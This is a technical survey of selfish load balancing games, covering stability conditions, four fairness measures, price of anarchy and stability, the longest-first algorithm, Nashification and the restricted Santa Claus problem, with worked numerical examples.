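# Fair load balancing when each task belongs to a selfish owner

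## Selfish task owners, stable assignments and measures of fairness

Load balancing means spreading work over several machines so that no machine has much more to do than the rest. In the classical version, a central scheduler decides where each task runs. In the selfish version, each task has an owner who picks its machine and cares only about how soon that task finishes. Examples include users choosing among network links and customers of a computing centre choosing among its servers. Vöcking's textbook chapter *Selfish Load Balancing* (2007) treats this situation as a game and compares its outcomes with the best that a central scheduler could achieve.

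The algorithmic study of scheduling games goes back to *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999), which considers users sending traffic over parallel links and compares their worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. In the other classic model, from *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001), the machine operators are selfish. Each operator privately knows how long every task would take on their machine, and the designer uses payments to get them to report these times honestly and do the work. Bounds do not carry over from one model to the other, so anyone who looks up a theorem on selfish scheduling should check whether it assumes selfish task owners or selfish machine operators.

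### The model and the stability condition

An instance consists of machines and tasks with positive sizes. Each owner places their whole task on one machine, and the owners' choices together form an assignment. The load of a machine is the total size of the tasks on it. If all machines work at the same speed, the load is also the time a machine needs to finish its tasks.

An owner's cost is the load of the machine they use, so everyone on a machine has the same cost, whatever the size of their task. This looks wrong for a machine that runs tasks one after another, since the first task finishes long before the last. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou justified it by how networks handle traffic. A link splits messages into packets and sends packets from all its users in turn, so a user's transfer may end only when the link has cleared its whole load.

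They also considered a link that processes whole tasks in random order. The owner of a task of size p on a machine with load L then expects to wait for their own task and half of the remaining load, or p + (L − p)/2. On another machine with load L′, the expected wait would be p + L′/2. Moving pays when L′ is below L − p, the same condition as when the cost is the full load. If the machines start empty, random order therefore changes the waiting times but not the owners' choices. A fixed order, such as shortest task first, can change their choices, because an owner near the front of the queue can ignore most of the load. Lee, Abate and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fair Coordination in Strategic Scheduling* that the literature defines cost both as the finishing time of the task and as the finishing time of the machine. They choose the machine's finishing time because it is closer to congestion.

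Suppose now that a task of size p sits on a machine with load L and that another machine has load L′. If the owner moves, the load at the destination rises to L′ + p, and the owner pays all of it. Moving helps only if

**L′ + p < L.**

An assignment is stable when this inequality fails for every task and every other machine. Game theorists call such an assignment a pure Nash equilibrium, where "pure" means that each owner picks one machine rather than choosing at random. The inequality is strict, so an owner who would neither gain nor lose by moving stays on the same machine.

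When an owner moves to another machine, their own task adds to its load, so owners of large tasks have less reason to move. Two tasks of size 8 can share a machine with load 16 while another machine has a load of only 10, because either owner would face a load of 18 after moving. The owner of a task of size 1 on a machine with load 16 would move, because they would then face a load of only 11. A stable assignment can therefore remain unbalanced when the tasks on the busier machine are large.

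Chen, Epstein and colleagues, in *Maximizing the Minimum Load*, give a quick test of stability for machines of equal speed. An assignment is stable exactly when, for every task, the other tasks on its machine add up to no more than the smallest load on any machine. This is because the least loaded machine is the best place to move, and moving there lowers an owner's cost only if its load plus the owner's task is less than the load of the current machine. The owner of the smallest task on each machine has the most to gain, so it is enough to check that task. For example, suppose three machines have loads of 14, 12 and 12, and the first holds tasks of sizes 8, 4, 1 and 1. Subtracting the smallest task from 14 leaves 13, which exceeds 12, so the assignment is unstable because the owner of a unit task could cut their cost from 14 to 13 by moving.

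The condition rules out only moves that benefit a single owner acting alone. Several owners might still gain by moving together. Kleiman (2011), in *Packing, Scheduling and Covering Problems in a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, describes a stricter notion, the strong Nash equilibrium, that also rules out such joint moves. When owners act alone, a stable assignment always exists in this model. Often there are several, and they can differ considerably in quality.

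### Identical, related, restricted and unrelated machines

Machines with equal speeds are a special case. In *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games*, Chen and Huang (2025) classify machines into the usual four types by how long a task takes on each. A machine's load is then the sum of the running times of its tasks. Only the first term of the loss-or-gain comparison needs care, because the owner adds the task's running time on the new machine to that machine's load.

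| Machines | Running time of a task | The owner gains by moving when |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | its size p, on every machine | L′ + p < L |
| Related | p/s on a machine of speed s | L′ + p/s′ < L, where s′ is the new machine's speed |
| Restricted | p on the machines open to that task; the others cannot run it | L′ + p < L and the new machine is open to the task |
| Unrelated | an arbitrary number for each pair of task and machine | L′ + t′ < L, where t′ is the running time on the new machine |

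When machines have different speeds, the least loaded machine may no longer be the best destination. Suppose an owner has a task of size 4 on a machine with load 6. A slow machine of speed 1 has load 3, and a fast one of speed 4 has load 4. The owner would end up with a load of 7 on the slow machine and 5 on the fast one. The quick test above therefore fails, and one has to check each destination.

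Restrictions on which machines can run a task can make loads uneven even when no owner acts selfishly. For example, if two tasks of size 5 can run only on the first of two machines, the loads are 10 and 0 no matter who assigns the tasks. To tell whether the owners' choices did any harm, a designer therefore has to compare the loads with those of the best assignment the restrictions allow.

### Four measures of fairness

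Stability depends only on what the owners want. Chen and colleagues stress that the set of stable assignments is the same whatever the designer's aim. Measures the designer might adopt include the largest load, the smallest load, the ratio of the two, and a geometric mean of the owners' costs.

The *largest load*, which schedulers call the makespan, is the load that the worst-off owners face and also the time at which all the work is done. Minimising it protects the owners on the busiest machine, which welfare economists call an egalitarian aim. The makespan ignores how load is spread over the other machines, so three machines with loads 16, 16 and 6 score the same as three with loads 16, 11 and 11.

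The designer wants the *smallest load*, or cover, to be large. This benefits the people who depend on the machine with the least work, such as a supplier whose income rises with the work that arrives. When tasks have no selfish owners, computer scientists call this problem machine covering or the Santa Claus problem, in which the machines stand for children and the tasks for presents, and Santa wants the least lucky child to do as well as possible. For task owners, the smallest load is the one the luckiest among them face, so raising it benefits none of them directly and only narrows the advantage of the luckiest. Chen and colleagues, who introduced this aim into the study of selfish task owners, motivate it by quality of service and the fair sharing of resources. Each owner looks for a low load while the designer tries to raise the lowest one, so private and social goals differ unusually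 sharply.

The *load ratio* is the largest load divided by the smallest. Since loads are costs, it is the factor by which the worst-off owner's cost exceeds the best-off owner's, and Chen and colleagues therefore call it the envy-ratio. It should be close to 1, so that no owner is much worse off than another in relative terms. It stays the same if every task doubles in size or if load shifts among the machines between the most and least loaded. It is defined only if every machine has at least one task, because otherwise the smallest load is zero.

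The last measure takes every owner into account. The *Nash social welfare* is the geometric mean of the owners' costs, weighted by task size: raise each owner's cost to the power of their task's size, multiply the results, and take the root whose order is the total size W. All owners on a machine share its load, and their sizes add up to that load when machines are identical. For loads L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ the formula then becomes

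**(L₁^L₁ · L₂^L₂ · … · Lₘ^Lₘ)^(1/W).**

In *Nash Social Welfare in Selfish and Online Load Balancing*, Bilò, Monaco and colleagues (2020) were the first to judge selfish load balancing by the geometric mean of the owners' costs, where smaller is better. They present it as a compromise between the egalitarian aim of lowering the largest cost and the utilitarian aim of lowering the average. One owner with an enormous task can almost alone determine both the largest cost and the average. The geometric mean responds only to proportional changes, so the other owners' costs still affect it. It also allows each owner's cost to be measured relative to the time they would need if they had the fastest machine to themselves. This divides the geometric mean by the same constant in every assignment, so comparisons between assignments don't change.

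Bilò and colleagues add that the balance between equity and efficiency holds for costs as well as for benefits. This is doubtful as a general claim about costs. Two owners with equal weights and costs of 1 and 9 have a geometric mean of 3, while two with costs of 4 and 4 have a geometric mean of 4. The first pair therefore scores better, although it is less equal and its total cost is higher. In load balancing, the weights correct this problem. The logarithm of the formula above is the sum of the terms L ln L, divided by W. Because L ln L curves upwards, shifting work from a busier machine to a less busy one lowers the sum as long as the shift is smaller than the gap between the loads, so equal loads are best by this measure. If each owner counted equally regardless of task size, equal loads might not be best, as an instance below shows.

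On identical machines, all four measures depend only on the loads, so they do not show whether owners of equal tasks have equal costs. Lee and colleagues treat this as a separate property, equality, which requires owners of equal tasks to use machines with equal loads. If three tasks of size 1 are split as evenly as possible between two machines, the loads are 2 and 1, which violates equality because two owners have a cost of 2 and the third has a cost of 1. Putting all three tasks on one machine satisfies equality, but it leaves the other machine idle and raises every owner's cost to 3. Equality therefore requires neither low loads nor balanced ones. Lee and colleagues combine it with conditions on envy between owners of different tasks.

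### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

For any of these measures, the *price of anarchy* tells how many times worse than the optimum a stable assignment can be. The optimum ranges over all assignments, stable or not. For the largest load, the load ratio and the geometric mean one divides the worst stable value by the optimal value:

**price of anarchy = worst stable value / optimal value.**

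The smallest load should be large, so its ratio is the optimal value divided by the worst stable value. Either way, the ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 when every stable assignment is optimal. If there are fewer tasks than machines, the smallest load is zero in every assignment, and Chen and colleagues set the ratio to 1 by convention. One can compute the price of anarchy for a single instance or for a class, such as all instances with three identical machines. For a class, it is the smallest number that no instance's ratio exceeds.

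Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou called the price of anarchy the "coordination ratio" in 1999; the now usual name appears in their journal version, *Worst-case equilibria* (2009). They compared it with two ratios that computer scientists already used. An approximation ratio measures how much solution quality is lost because computing power is limited, and a competitive ratio measures how much is lost because the future is unknown. The price of anarchy measures how much is lost because of a lack of coordination.

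The *price of stability* uses the best stable assignment instead of the worst. Kleiman writes that Schulz and Stier Moses suggested this comparison and that Anshelevich and co-authors named it.

Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues explain the use of the price of stability in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. In many networks, a protocol proposes a solution, and each user can accept it or defect. The designer looks for the best proposal from which no user wants to defect on their own, and the price of stability measures how much worse that proposal is than the best solution without this restriction.

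The price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ greatly when users share the cost of network links. Suppose k users choose between two parallel links, one costing 1 and the other costing k, and the users of each link split its cost equally. If all of them use the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switches alone to the cheap link still pays 1, so the assignment is stable, although it costs k times the optimum. If all of them use the cheap link, each pays 1/k, and this assignment is both stable and optimal. In this instance, the price of anarchy is therefore k and the price of stability is 1.

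Which ratio a designer should use depends on how much they can influence the starting assignment. When owners choose machines freely, only the price of anarchy gives a guarantee. A designer who can propose an assignment and trust owners to stay unless they would gain by moving can rely on the price of stability. For identical machines, Chen and colleagues prove that the price of stability is 1 for both the smallest load and the load ratio, while the price of anarchy is 1.7 for the smallest load and 2 for the load ratio.

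### Example A: a poor stable assignment and a good one

An instance from Chen and colleagues has three identical machines and eight tasks of sizes 8, 8, 8, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1. One stable assignment puts two tasks of size 8 on the first machine, the three tasks of size 4 on the second, and the remaining task of size 8 with both unit tasks on the third. The loads are 16, 12 and 10. Without its smallest task, each of the two busier machines would have a load of 8, which is below the smallest load of 10, so no owner wants to move.

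A better assignment gives every machine one 8 and one 4, then adds a unit task to each of two machines, for loads of 13, 13 and 12. The owner of a unit task would still face a load of 13 after moving to the third machine, and so stays. In their example of an assignment that maximizes the smallest load, Chen and colleagues put both unit tasks on one machine, which gives loads of 14, 12 and 12. This assignment is equally good by their measure, but it is the unstable one tested earlier. An optimal assignment can therefore be unstable even when a stable one with the same value exists.

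| Measure | Loads 16, 12, 10 | Loads 13, 13, 12 | Factor lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest load | 16 | 13 | 1.23 |
| Smallest load | 10 | 12 | 1.20 |
| Load ratio | 1.60 | 1.08 | 1.48 |
| Nash social welfare | 12.91 | 12.68 | 1.02 |

The geometric mean is (16¹⁶ · 12¹² · 10¹⁰)^(1/38) for the first assignment and (13¹³ · 13¹³ · 12¹²)^(1/38) for the second. No assignment improves on 13, 13 and 12 by any of the four measures, because the average load is 12⅔ and whole-number loads cannot be closer together. No stable assignment is worse than 16, 12 and 10 by any of them, because the quick test rules out every load above 16 and every load below 10. The last column therefore gives the price of anarchy of this instance, and its price of stability is 1 under all four measures.

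The factors range from 1.02 to 1.48 for the same pair of assignments, but they are not on a common scale. The load ratio combines the rise in the highest load with the fall in the lowest, while the geometric mean averages over all the work and cannot fall below 12⅔ here. A designer who is told that selfish choice makes an assignment only 2 per cent worse therefore needs to know which measure was used.

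The owners would disagree about whether the good assignment improves on the poor one. It helps only the two owners of the 8s that shared a machine, whose costs fall from 16 to 13 or 12. The cost stays the same for one owner of a 4 and rises for the other five owners, including those of the unit tasks, whose costs go from 10 to 13. With all owners weighted equally, the average cost rises from 12.25 to 12.75 and the geometric mean from about 12.04 to 12.74. The good assignment is still better on Nash social welfare because the measure weights owners by size, and the two who gain own 16 of the 38 units of work.

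Neither assignment treats equal owners equally, either. Under the good one, two owners of size-8 tasks are on machines with load 13 and the third is on a machine with load 12. In fact, no stable assignment of these tasks satisfies equality. If the three 8s were on three different machines, all loads would have to equal 12⅔, which is impossible because the task sizes are whole numbers. If two of them shared a machine and the third were elsewhere, both machines would need the same load of at least 16. The third machine would then have a load of at most 6, so an owner of one of the paired 8s would move there. If all three 8s shared a machine, its load would be at least 24 and some other machine would have a load of at most 7, so an owner would again move.

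### Example B: two stable assignments, two different optima

In example A, one assignment happened to be best by all four measures. Chen and colleagues repeat an instance by Alon and co-authors with three identical machines and tasks of sizes 13, 9, 9, 6, 6 and 6, a total of 49. Here, how well an assignment does on each measure depends on whether the task of size 13 gets a machine to itself.

If the 13 has a machine to itself, the other tasks, which total 36, can be split evenly, with the two 9s on one machine and the three 6s on another. The loads are then 18, 18 and 13. This is the smallest possible largest load, since adding any task to the 13 would bring that machine to at least 19. Raising the smallest load above 13 requires putting another task on the machine with the 13. If that task is a 6, the remaining 30 units form two pairs of a 9 and a 6, and the loads are 19, 15 and 15. No assignment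 has a smallest load above 15.

Both assignments are stable. In the first, removing the smallest task from each machine with load 18 leaves loads of 9 and 12, neither above 13. In the second, removing the task of size 6 from the machine with load 19 leaves a load of 13, which is below 15. Selfish owners will accept either assignment, so their behaviour gives the designer no reason to prefer one aim to the other.

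The other two measures favour loads of 19, 15 and 15 over 18, 18 and 13. The load ratio is 1.27 against 1.38, and the geometric mean is about 16.44 against 16.51. Equal treatment favours 18, 18 and 13, where both owners of 9s and all three owners of 6s face a load of 18. With 19, 15 and 15, one owner of a 6 faces a load of 19 while the other two face 15. The choice affects the owner of the 13 most, who faces a load of 13 alone and 19 when sharing a machine. Making that owner share would lower the load by 3 for each of four other owners.

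Loads of 18, 18 and 13 are better for meeting a deadline for the last task, while loads of 19, 15 and 15 are better for keeping a promise to give each machine's operator a minimum amount of work.

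## Computing near-equal loads that no owner wants to leave

A designer who knows the size of every task can propose an assignment, but it lasts only if no owner wants to leave. In example A, one assignment with the best possible smallest load was unstable, but another was stable. On identical machines, at least one of the best assignments for each of the four measures is always stable. Computing such an assignment is hard, and fast algorithms only come close to the optimum.

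### Why a best assignment can always be stable

To compare two assignments, we list the loads of each from largest to smallest and look at the first position where the lists differ. The list with the smaller load there is *lexicographically* smaller. For example, 13, 13, 12 is lexicographically smaller than 14, 12, 12 because 13 is less than 14.

Chen and colleagues use this order to prove the result for the smallest load. There are finitely many assignments, so among those with the best possible smallest load, at least one has a lexicographically smallest list. Suppose this assignment is unstable.

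1. Some owner then has a task of size p on a machine with load L and would gain by moving to a machine with load L′, so L′ + p < L.
2. After the move, the two machines have loads L − p and L′ + p. The inequality also gives L − p > L′, so both new loads lie strictly between L′ and L.
3. Since neither new load is below L′ and the other machines have not changed, the smallest load has not fallen. The new assignment is still optimal.
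4. All loads above L are as before, and one machine fewer has load L. The first change in the sorted list is therefore a decrease, and the new list is lexicographically smaller.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict how the assignment was chosen, so the assignment must be stable. The price of stability for the smallest load is 1.

Step 2 also shows that the move cannot raise the largest load, because both new loads are below L. If the smallest load does not fall and the largest does not rise, their ratio does not rise either. The same proof therefore works for the load ratio and for the largest load, if in each case it starts from the assignments that are best by that measure.

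For the largest load, it is enough to take the assignment with the lexicographically smallest list. The list begins with the largest load, so this assignment makes that load as low as possible, and it is also stable. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2009), in *The structure and complexity of Nash equilibria for a selfish routing game*, credit this argument to Kurt Mehlhorn and use it to show that a stable assignment always exists. Their version also covers machines of different speeds, because it needs only that both new loads are below L. The proof for the smallest load also needs both to be above L′, which can fail when speeds differ.

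Nash social welfare gives a stronger result. An owner gains by moving exactly when the task is smaller than the gap between the two loads, and moving such a task always lowers the size-weighted geometric mean. Every assignment that is optimal by this measure is therefore stable, so the designer can choose any of them.

### Why finding one is hard

The proof does not provide a practical method, because following it literally would mean comparing all mⁿ assignments of n tasks to m machines. There are 6,561 assignments in example A, but 10⁵⁰ for 50 tasks on ten machines.

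Fotakis and colleagues show that a fast algorithm for finding the best stable assignment in every instance is unlikely to exist. Their proof uses 3-Partition, which asks whether 3m whole numbers that add up to mB, each between B/4 and B/2, can be split into m groups that each add up to B. The numbers become the sizes of tasks to be assigned to m machines. If such groups exist, assigning one to each machine gives every machine a load of B, and the assignment is stable because no owner gains by moving a task when all loads are equal. If they do not exist, every assignment leaves some machine with a load above B. An algorithm that always found the best stable assignment would therefore also solve 3-Partition.

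3-Partition is NP-complete even when all the numbers are fairly small, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The other three measures are hard to optimize on the same instances, because each reaches its ideal value only when all loads are equal.

Fotakis and colleagues prove that finding the worst stable assignment is just as hard. A designer therefore cannot, in general, compute the price of anarchy for their own instance and has to rely on bounds that hold for a whole class of instances.

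### The longest-first algorithm

A simple algorithm called LPT ("longest processing time") always returns a stable assignment, though not always the best one. It sorts the tasks from largest to smallest and places each in turn on the machine with the lowest load so far. Here, "longest-first" refers to this central algorithm, not to a rule for ordering the tasks in a single machine's queue.

To see that the result is stable, suppose that the tasks placed so far form a stable assignment and that the algorithm adds a task of size p to the least loaded machine, whose load is ℓ. Three groups of owners might want to move:

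- The owner of the new task faces a load of ℓ + p. Every other machine has a load of at least ℓ, so moving would not help.
- Owners on the other machines have the same load as before, and no machine has become less busy. They had no reason to move before, and they have none now.
- Owners who were already on the chosen machine now face ℓ + p too. Their tasks are at least as large as p, because the algorithm placed them earlier. Moving would cost them at least ℓ plus their own size, which is no less than ℓ + p.

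The assignment is therefore still stable after each step, including the last. Only the argument for the third group depends on the sorting. If a planner places tasks of sizes 1, 2 and 3 on two machines in increasing order, the tasks of sizes 1 and 3 share a machine, and the loads are 4 and 2. The owner of the size 1 task would then move to the other machine, where the load would become 3. The introduction to Fotakis and colleagues' paper describes the order as non-decreasing, but the algorithm needs non-increasing order. Sorting takes most of the time, and Lee and colleagues give the total as proportional to n log n, which is fast even for millions of tasks.

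In example A, longest-first puts the three 8s on separate machines and then adds a 4 to each, which brings every load to 12. The first unit task raises one load to 13, so the second goes to a machine still at 12, and the final loads are 13, 13 and 12. This is the best assignment by all four measures.

In example B, it places the 13 and the two 9s on separate machines, adds a 6 to each 9, and puts the last 6 with the 13. The loads are 19, 15 and 15. This is the assignment that is best by every measure except the largest load.

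The measures can disagree even more. *Comparing the Minimum Completion Times of Two Longest-First Scheduling-Heuristics* (Walter, 2010) gives an instance with three machines and tasks of sizes 46, 39, 27, 26, 16, 13 and 10.

| Tasks on each machine | Loads | Best for |
|---|---|---|
| 46, 16 / 39, 13, 10 / 27, 26 | 62, 62, 53 | Largest load |
| 46, 10 / 39, 26 / 27, 16, 13 | 56, 65, 56 | Smallest load |
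| 46, 13 / 39, 16 / 27, 26, 10 | 59, 55, 63 | Load ratio and Nash social welfare |

The last assignment is best by Walter's third criterion, the difference between the largest and smallest loads, and also by the load ratio and the geometric mean. All three assignments are stable. Longest-first returns the last one, whose largest and smallest loads are each one unit worse than the best.

### How close a central planner can get

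For the largest load, longest-first is never worse than the optimum by more than a factor of

**4/3 − 1/(3m),**

which Ronald Graham proved in 1969. To see why, take the busiest machine at the end and let p be the size of the last task it received. Tasks placed later did not raise the largest load, so one can ignore them, and p is then the smallest size. Write W for the total size of the remaining tasks and OPT for their best possible largest load.

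If p is at most OPT/3, the bound follows from the average load. The machine had the lowest load when the algorithm placed the task, so its load was then at most the average, (W − p)/m. Its final load is therefore at most (W − p)/m + p, or W/m + (1 − 1/m)p. The average load W/m cannot exceed OPT, and replacing p by OPT/3 gives the bound. If p is larger than OPT/3, no machine in the best assignment can hold three tasks. Among the tasks that must share a machine, it is then best to pair the largest with the smallest, and longest-first does this.

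The first half of the proof also explains why many small tasks are easy to balance. If no task is larger than a fraction ε of the optimal largest load, longest-first is within a factor of 1 + ε of that optimum, according to lecture notes from the University of Illinois. For example, if each task is at most 2 per cent of the optimum, the largest load is at most 2 per cent above it. *Longest Processing Time rule for identical parallel machines revisited* (2018) describes the algorithm as usually much better in practice than its worst-case ratio, especially when there are many tasks. In a talk, Della Croce (2021) presented a modified version with a bound of 4/3 − 1/(3(m − 1)) for m machines, where m is at least three. On three machines, this lowers the worst-case ratio from 1.22 to 1.17.

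Walter reports a result by Csirik and co-authors that, on m machines, longest-first makes the smallest load at least (3m − 1)/(4m − 2) of the optimum. As a loss factor, this is (4m − 2)/(3m − 1), which is 1.2 for two machines and approaches 4/3 as m grows. For the load ratio, Chen and colleagues cite a bound of exactly 1.4 by Coffman and Langston.

Five tasks of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 reach all three bounds for two machines. Longest-first separates the 3s, adds a 2 to each, and puts the last 2 on a machine with load 5. The loads are then 7 and 5, while putting the 3s together would give 6 and 6. The largest load is 7/6 of the optimum, the optimal smallest load is 6/5 of the one achieved, and the load ratio is 7/5 instead of 1. The result is still stable, because the owner of a 2 on the busier machine would also face a load of 7 after moving.

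If the planner places tasks on the least loaded machine one by one without sorting them first, the smallest load on m machines may be only 1/m of the optimum. Walter's example has m − 1 tasks of size m and m tasks of size 1. On three machines, placing the small tasks first gives loads of 4, 4 and 1, whereas placing the large tasks first gives 3, 3 and 3.

A designer may also want every machine to run the same number of tasks, for instance because each task has a fixed handling cost. Walter studies a version of longest-first that places tasks in rounds, one per machine. It never beats ordinary longest-first on the largest or the smallest load, and on m machines its smallest load can come close to 1/m of the optimum. In Walter's experiments with two machines and random task sizes, the two versions achieved the same smallest load 75 per cent of the time when the number of tasks was even and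 87.5 per cent when it was odd. Selfish owners may also want to leave the schedule that the rounds produce. With tasks of sizes 3, 1, 1 and 1 on two machines, the loads are 4 and 2, and the owner of the 1 that shares a machine with the 3 would move to the other machine. A designer who needs equal numbers of tasks may therefore have to forbid moves.

A planner with more computing time can get closer to the optimum. An *approximation scheme* is a family of algorithms that gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum for any ε > 0 the planner chooses. For each fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in the instance size, but it grows very steeply as ε shrinks. Hochbaum and Shmoys found such a scheme for minimizing the largest load, and Woeginger found one for maximizing the smallest.

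| Measure | Longest-first loses at most a factor of | Approximation scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Largest load | 4/3 − 1/(3m) | Hochbaum and Shmoys |
| Smallest load | (4m − 2)/(3m − 1) | Woeginger |
| Load ratio | 1.4 | Neither of these two |
| Nash social welfare | the price of anarchy for this measure | Neither of these two |

Combining the two schemes does not give a scheme for the load ratio, because the assignment that minimizes the largest load may differ from the one that maximizes the smallest load, as in example B. The entry for Nash social welfare follows from stability alone, because longest-first returns a stable assignment, which cannot be worse than the worst stable one.

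The table shows that when a planner proposes an assignment instead of leaving owners to choose freely, the worst-case loss falls from 1.7 to at most 4/3 for the smallest load and from 2 to 1.4 for the load ratio.

### Making any assignment stable without loss

Assignments from an approximation scheme, a general-purpose optimiser or a person using a spreadsheet may be unstable, because stability is not the goal. On identical machines, the planner can quickly make any of them stable.

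In *Nashification and the Coordination Ratio for a Selfish Routing Game*, Feldmann, Gairing and colleagues (2003) use *Nashification* to mean turning an assignment into a stable one without raising the largest load. For identical machines, they describe a procedure by Gairing and co-authors in which the planner goes through the tasks once, from largest to smallest, and moves each to the least loaded machine if its owner would gain.

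One pass is enough because a move never gives the owner of an equal or larger task a new reason to move. Suppose a task of size p moves from a machine with load L to the least loaded machine, which has load L′. Consider an owner who was content before this move and whose task has size q ≥ p.

- The only machine that has become less busy is the one the task left. Its new load, L − p, is still above L′. An owner who did not want to join the machine with load L′ will not want to join this one either.
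- If the owner is on the machine that received the task, they now face L′ + p. Every other machine has a load of at least L′, so leaving would cost at least L′ + q, which is no improvement.

Once the planner has dealt with a task, its owner therefore stays content through all the later moves of smaller tasks.

Take the tasks of example A and start from a bad assignment: two 8s on the first machine, an 8 and two 4s on the second, and a 4 and both unit tasks on the third. The loads are 16, 16 and 6. The pass makes three moves:

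| Move | Sorted loads afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 16, 16, 6 |
| An 8 leaves the first machine for the third | 16, 14, 8 |
| A 4 leaves the second machine for the first | 14, 12, 12 |
| A 1 leaves the third machine for one with load 12 | 13, 13, 12 |

Each list is lexicographically smaller than the one before, as the proof above requires. The largest load never rises and the smallest never falls. Here the pass ends at the optimum, but in general it guarantees only a stable assignment no worse than the starting one.

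Feldmann and colleagues' guarantee concerns the largest load, but on identical machines it extends to all four measures. Every move in the pass benefits the owner who makes it, and such a move cannot worsen the smallest load, the load ratio or the geometric mean either. A planner can therefore run Woeginger's scheme and then the pass to get a stable assignment whose smallest load is still within a factor of 1 + ε of the best.

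The number of steps depends on the order in which owners move. If the order is unfavourable, that number can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of tasks, even on identical machines. Feldmann and colleagues also give a fast procedure for machines of different speeds. It sometimes moves tasks against their owners' interests along the way, and it guarantees only that the largest load does not increase.

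### The Santa Claus problem: tasks that only some machines can run

When each task can run on only some of the machines, guaranteeing a good smallest load becomes much harder. In the Santa Claus problem, this means that only some of the children want each present. Papers on this problem often call the children "players", so a player in those papers is a machine, not the owner of a task.

According to *Distributed Santa Claus via Global Rounding* (2026), the best known fast algorithm, by Cheng and Mao, guarantees a smallest load within a factor of 4 + ε of the optimum. No fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 unless P = NP. It is not known whether the best achievable factor is 2, 4 or something in between.

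Algorithms of this kind usually begin by guessing the optimal value T, then try to give every machine a load of at least T/α, where α is the allowed approximation factor. A task is big if its size is at least T/α. A machine that receives one big task needs no others, so the algorithm chooses which machines get a big task and shares the small tasks among the rest.

A planner can estimate the optimal value more closely than anyone can yet match it with an actual assignment. The estimate comes from a linear program, an optimisation problem that allows fractional solutions and that computers can solve quickly. For a target T, the *configuration linear program* lists, for each machine, every bundle of permitted tasks with total size at least T. It then gives each machine fractions of bundles that add up to at least 1, without using any task more than once in total. Let T* be the highest target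 for which this is possible. A real assignment is a special case of a fractional one, so the true optimum cannot exceed T*.

Boehmer and Huang (2026), in *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus*, prove that the optimum is always at least T*/3.4. If T* is 34, some assignment gives every machine a load of at least 10, and none gives every machine more than 34. Haxell and Szabó proved the previous best factor, 3.534. An instance by Chan, Tang and Wu shows that the factor for this linear program cannot be less than 2.

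The proof represents each sufficiently large bundle as a point in a network and links two points if they belong to different machines and share a task. Choosing one point per machine, with no two linked, gives a valid assignment. Boehmer and Huang use a theorem from topology to show that such a choice exists, but the theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find it. The factor of 3.4 therefore helps a planner judge an assignment but not produce one. A planner who has found an assignment by other means can compare its smallest load with T*. If T* is 34 and the smallest load is 17, the assignment is within a factor of 2 of the optimum.

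The restrictions on which machines can run each task make the problem hard to approximate. If every machine can run every task, Woeginger's scheme applies. If the restrictions remain and a task's size can also vary from machine to machine, the best fast algorithms guarantee only a factor of m^ε for any fixed ε > 0, which grows with the number of machines m. The best known hardness result for this case is still a factor of 2.

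Small tasks help here too. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025) cites a result by Bezáková and Dani that guarantees every machine at least the optimal value minus the size of the largest task. If no task exceeds a tenth of the optimum, every machine gets at least 90 per cent of it, far better than a factor of 4. However, *Scheduling Problems with Constrained Rejections* (2025) shows that it is NP-hard even to give almost all machines almost the full value.

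None of these algorithms is designed to return a stable assignment, but the planner can still reach one without lowering the smallest load. For machines of equal speed, the lexicographic argument still holds when some moves are forbidden, because it concerns only the two machines involved in a permitted move. If owners who would gain move one at a time, the process must end and the smallest load never falls, so Cheng and Mao's factor still holds.

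The quick methods for finding a stable assignment no longer guarantee stability when some tasks can run only on certain machines. For example, longest-first might put a task of size 3 on the first of two machines, though it could run on either. If a task of size 2 can run only on the first machine, it has to go there too, and the owner of the size-3 task would then move to the empty second machine.

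A single repair pass can also fail. Suppose machine A has a load of 5, B is empty and C has a load of 7. A task of size 3 on C can also run on A, but its owner stays because moving would mean a load of 8. Later in the pass, a task of size 2 moves from A to B, and A's load falls to 3. The owner of the size-3 task would now face a load of 6 on A, and so wants to move. On identical machines without restrictions, this owner would have considered the empty machine B first.

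## Avoiding envy between owners of large and small tasks

If a coordinator recommends a stable assignment, no owner can gain by deviating from it alone, but the owners may still refuse to agree to it. For example, when three owners of equal tasks share two machines, every stable assignment gives one owner a machine to themselves, and each wants to be that one. Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025) warn that talks among all players can deadlock when there are several Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player can do better without another doing worse. They therefore assume that a group settles on an agreement only if it is credible (that is, stable), envy-free and Pareto-optimal.

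On identical machines, every stable assignment is Pareto optimal. Suppose we divide each owner's task size by their cost and add up the results. The owners on each machine contribute exactly 1 in total, so the sum equals the number of machines in use. Any change that lowered one owner's cost without raising anyone else's would increase the sum. If there are more tasks than machines, a stable assignment uses every machine, because an owner who shares a machine would move to an idle one. The sum is then as large as it can be, so no such change is possible. The coordinator therefore only has to combine stability with freedom from envy, which Lee and colleagues study for identical machines and more tasks than machines.

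### What counts as envy

An owner who envies another would like to take that owner's place, so that the other task leaves the machine and their own replaces it. Suppose the first owner has a task of size p on a machine with load L, and the other has a task of size p′ on a machine with load L′. After the replacement the first owner would pay L′ − p′ + p. This is less than L exactly when

**L′ − p′ < L − p.**

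The quantity L − p is the amount of other people's work on an owner's machine. Owners envy anyone for whom this amount is smaller. They cannot take that person's place unless that person leaves, so a stable assignment can contain a great deal of envy.

Lee and colleagues define these conditions, each of which must hold for every pair of owners or, for credibility, for every owner and every other machine:

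| Condition | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | L ≤ L′ + p | No owner gains by moving alone (stability) |
| Equality | If p = p′, then L = L′ | Owners of equal tasks pay the same |
| Envy-freeness | L − p ≤ L′ − p′ | Nobody would rather have another owner's place |
| Weak ordered envy-freeness | If p < p′ and the machines differ, then L − p ≤ L′ − p′ | Nobody envies the owner of a larger task |
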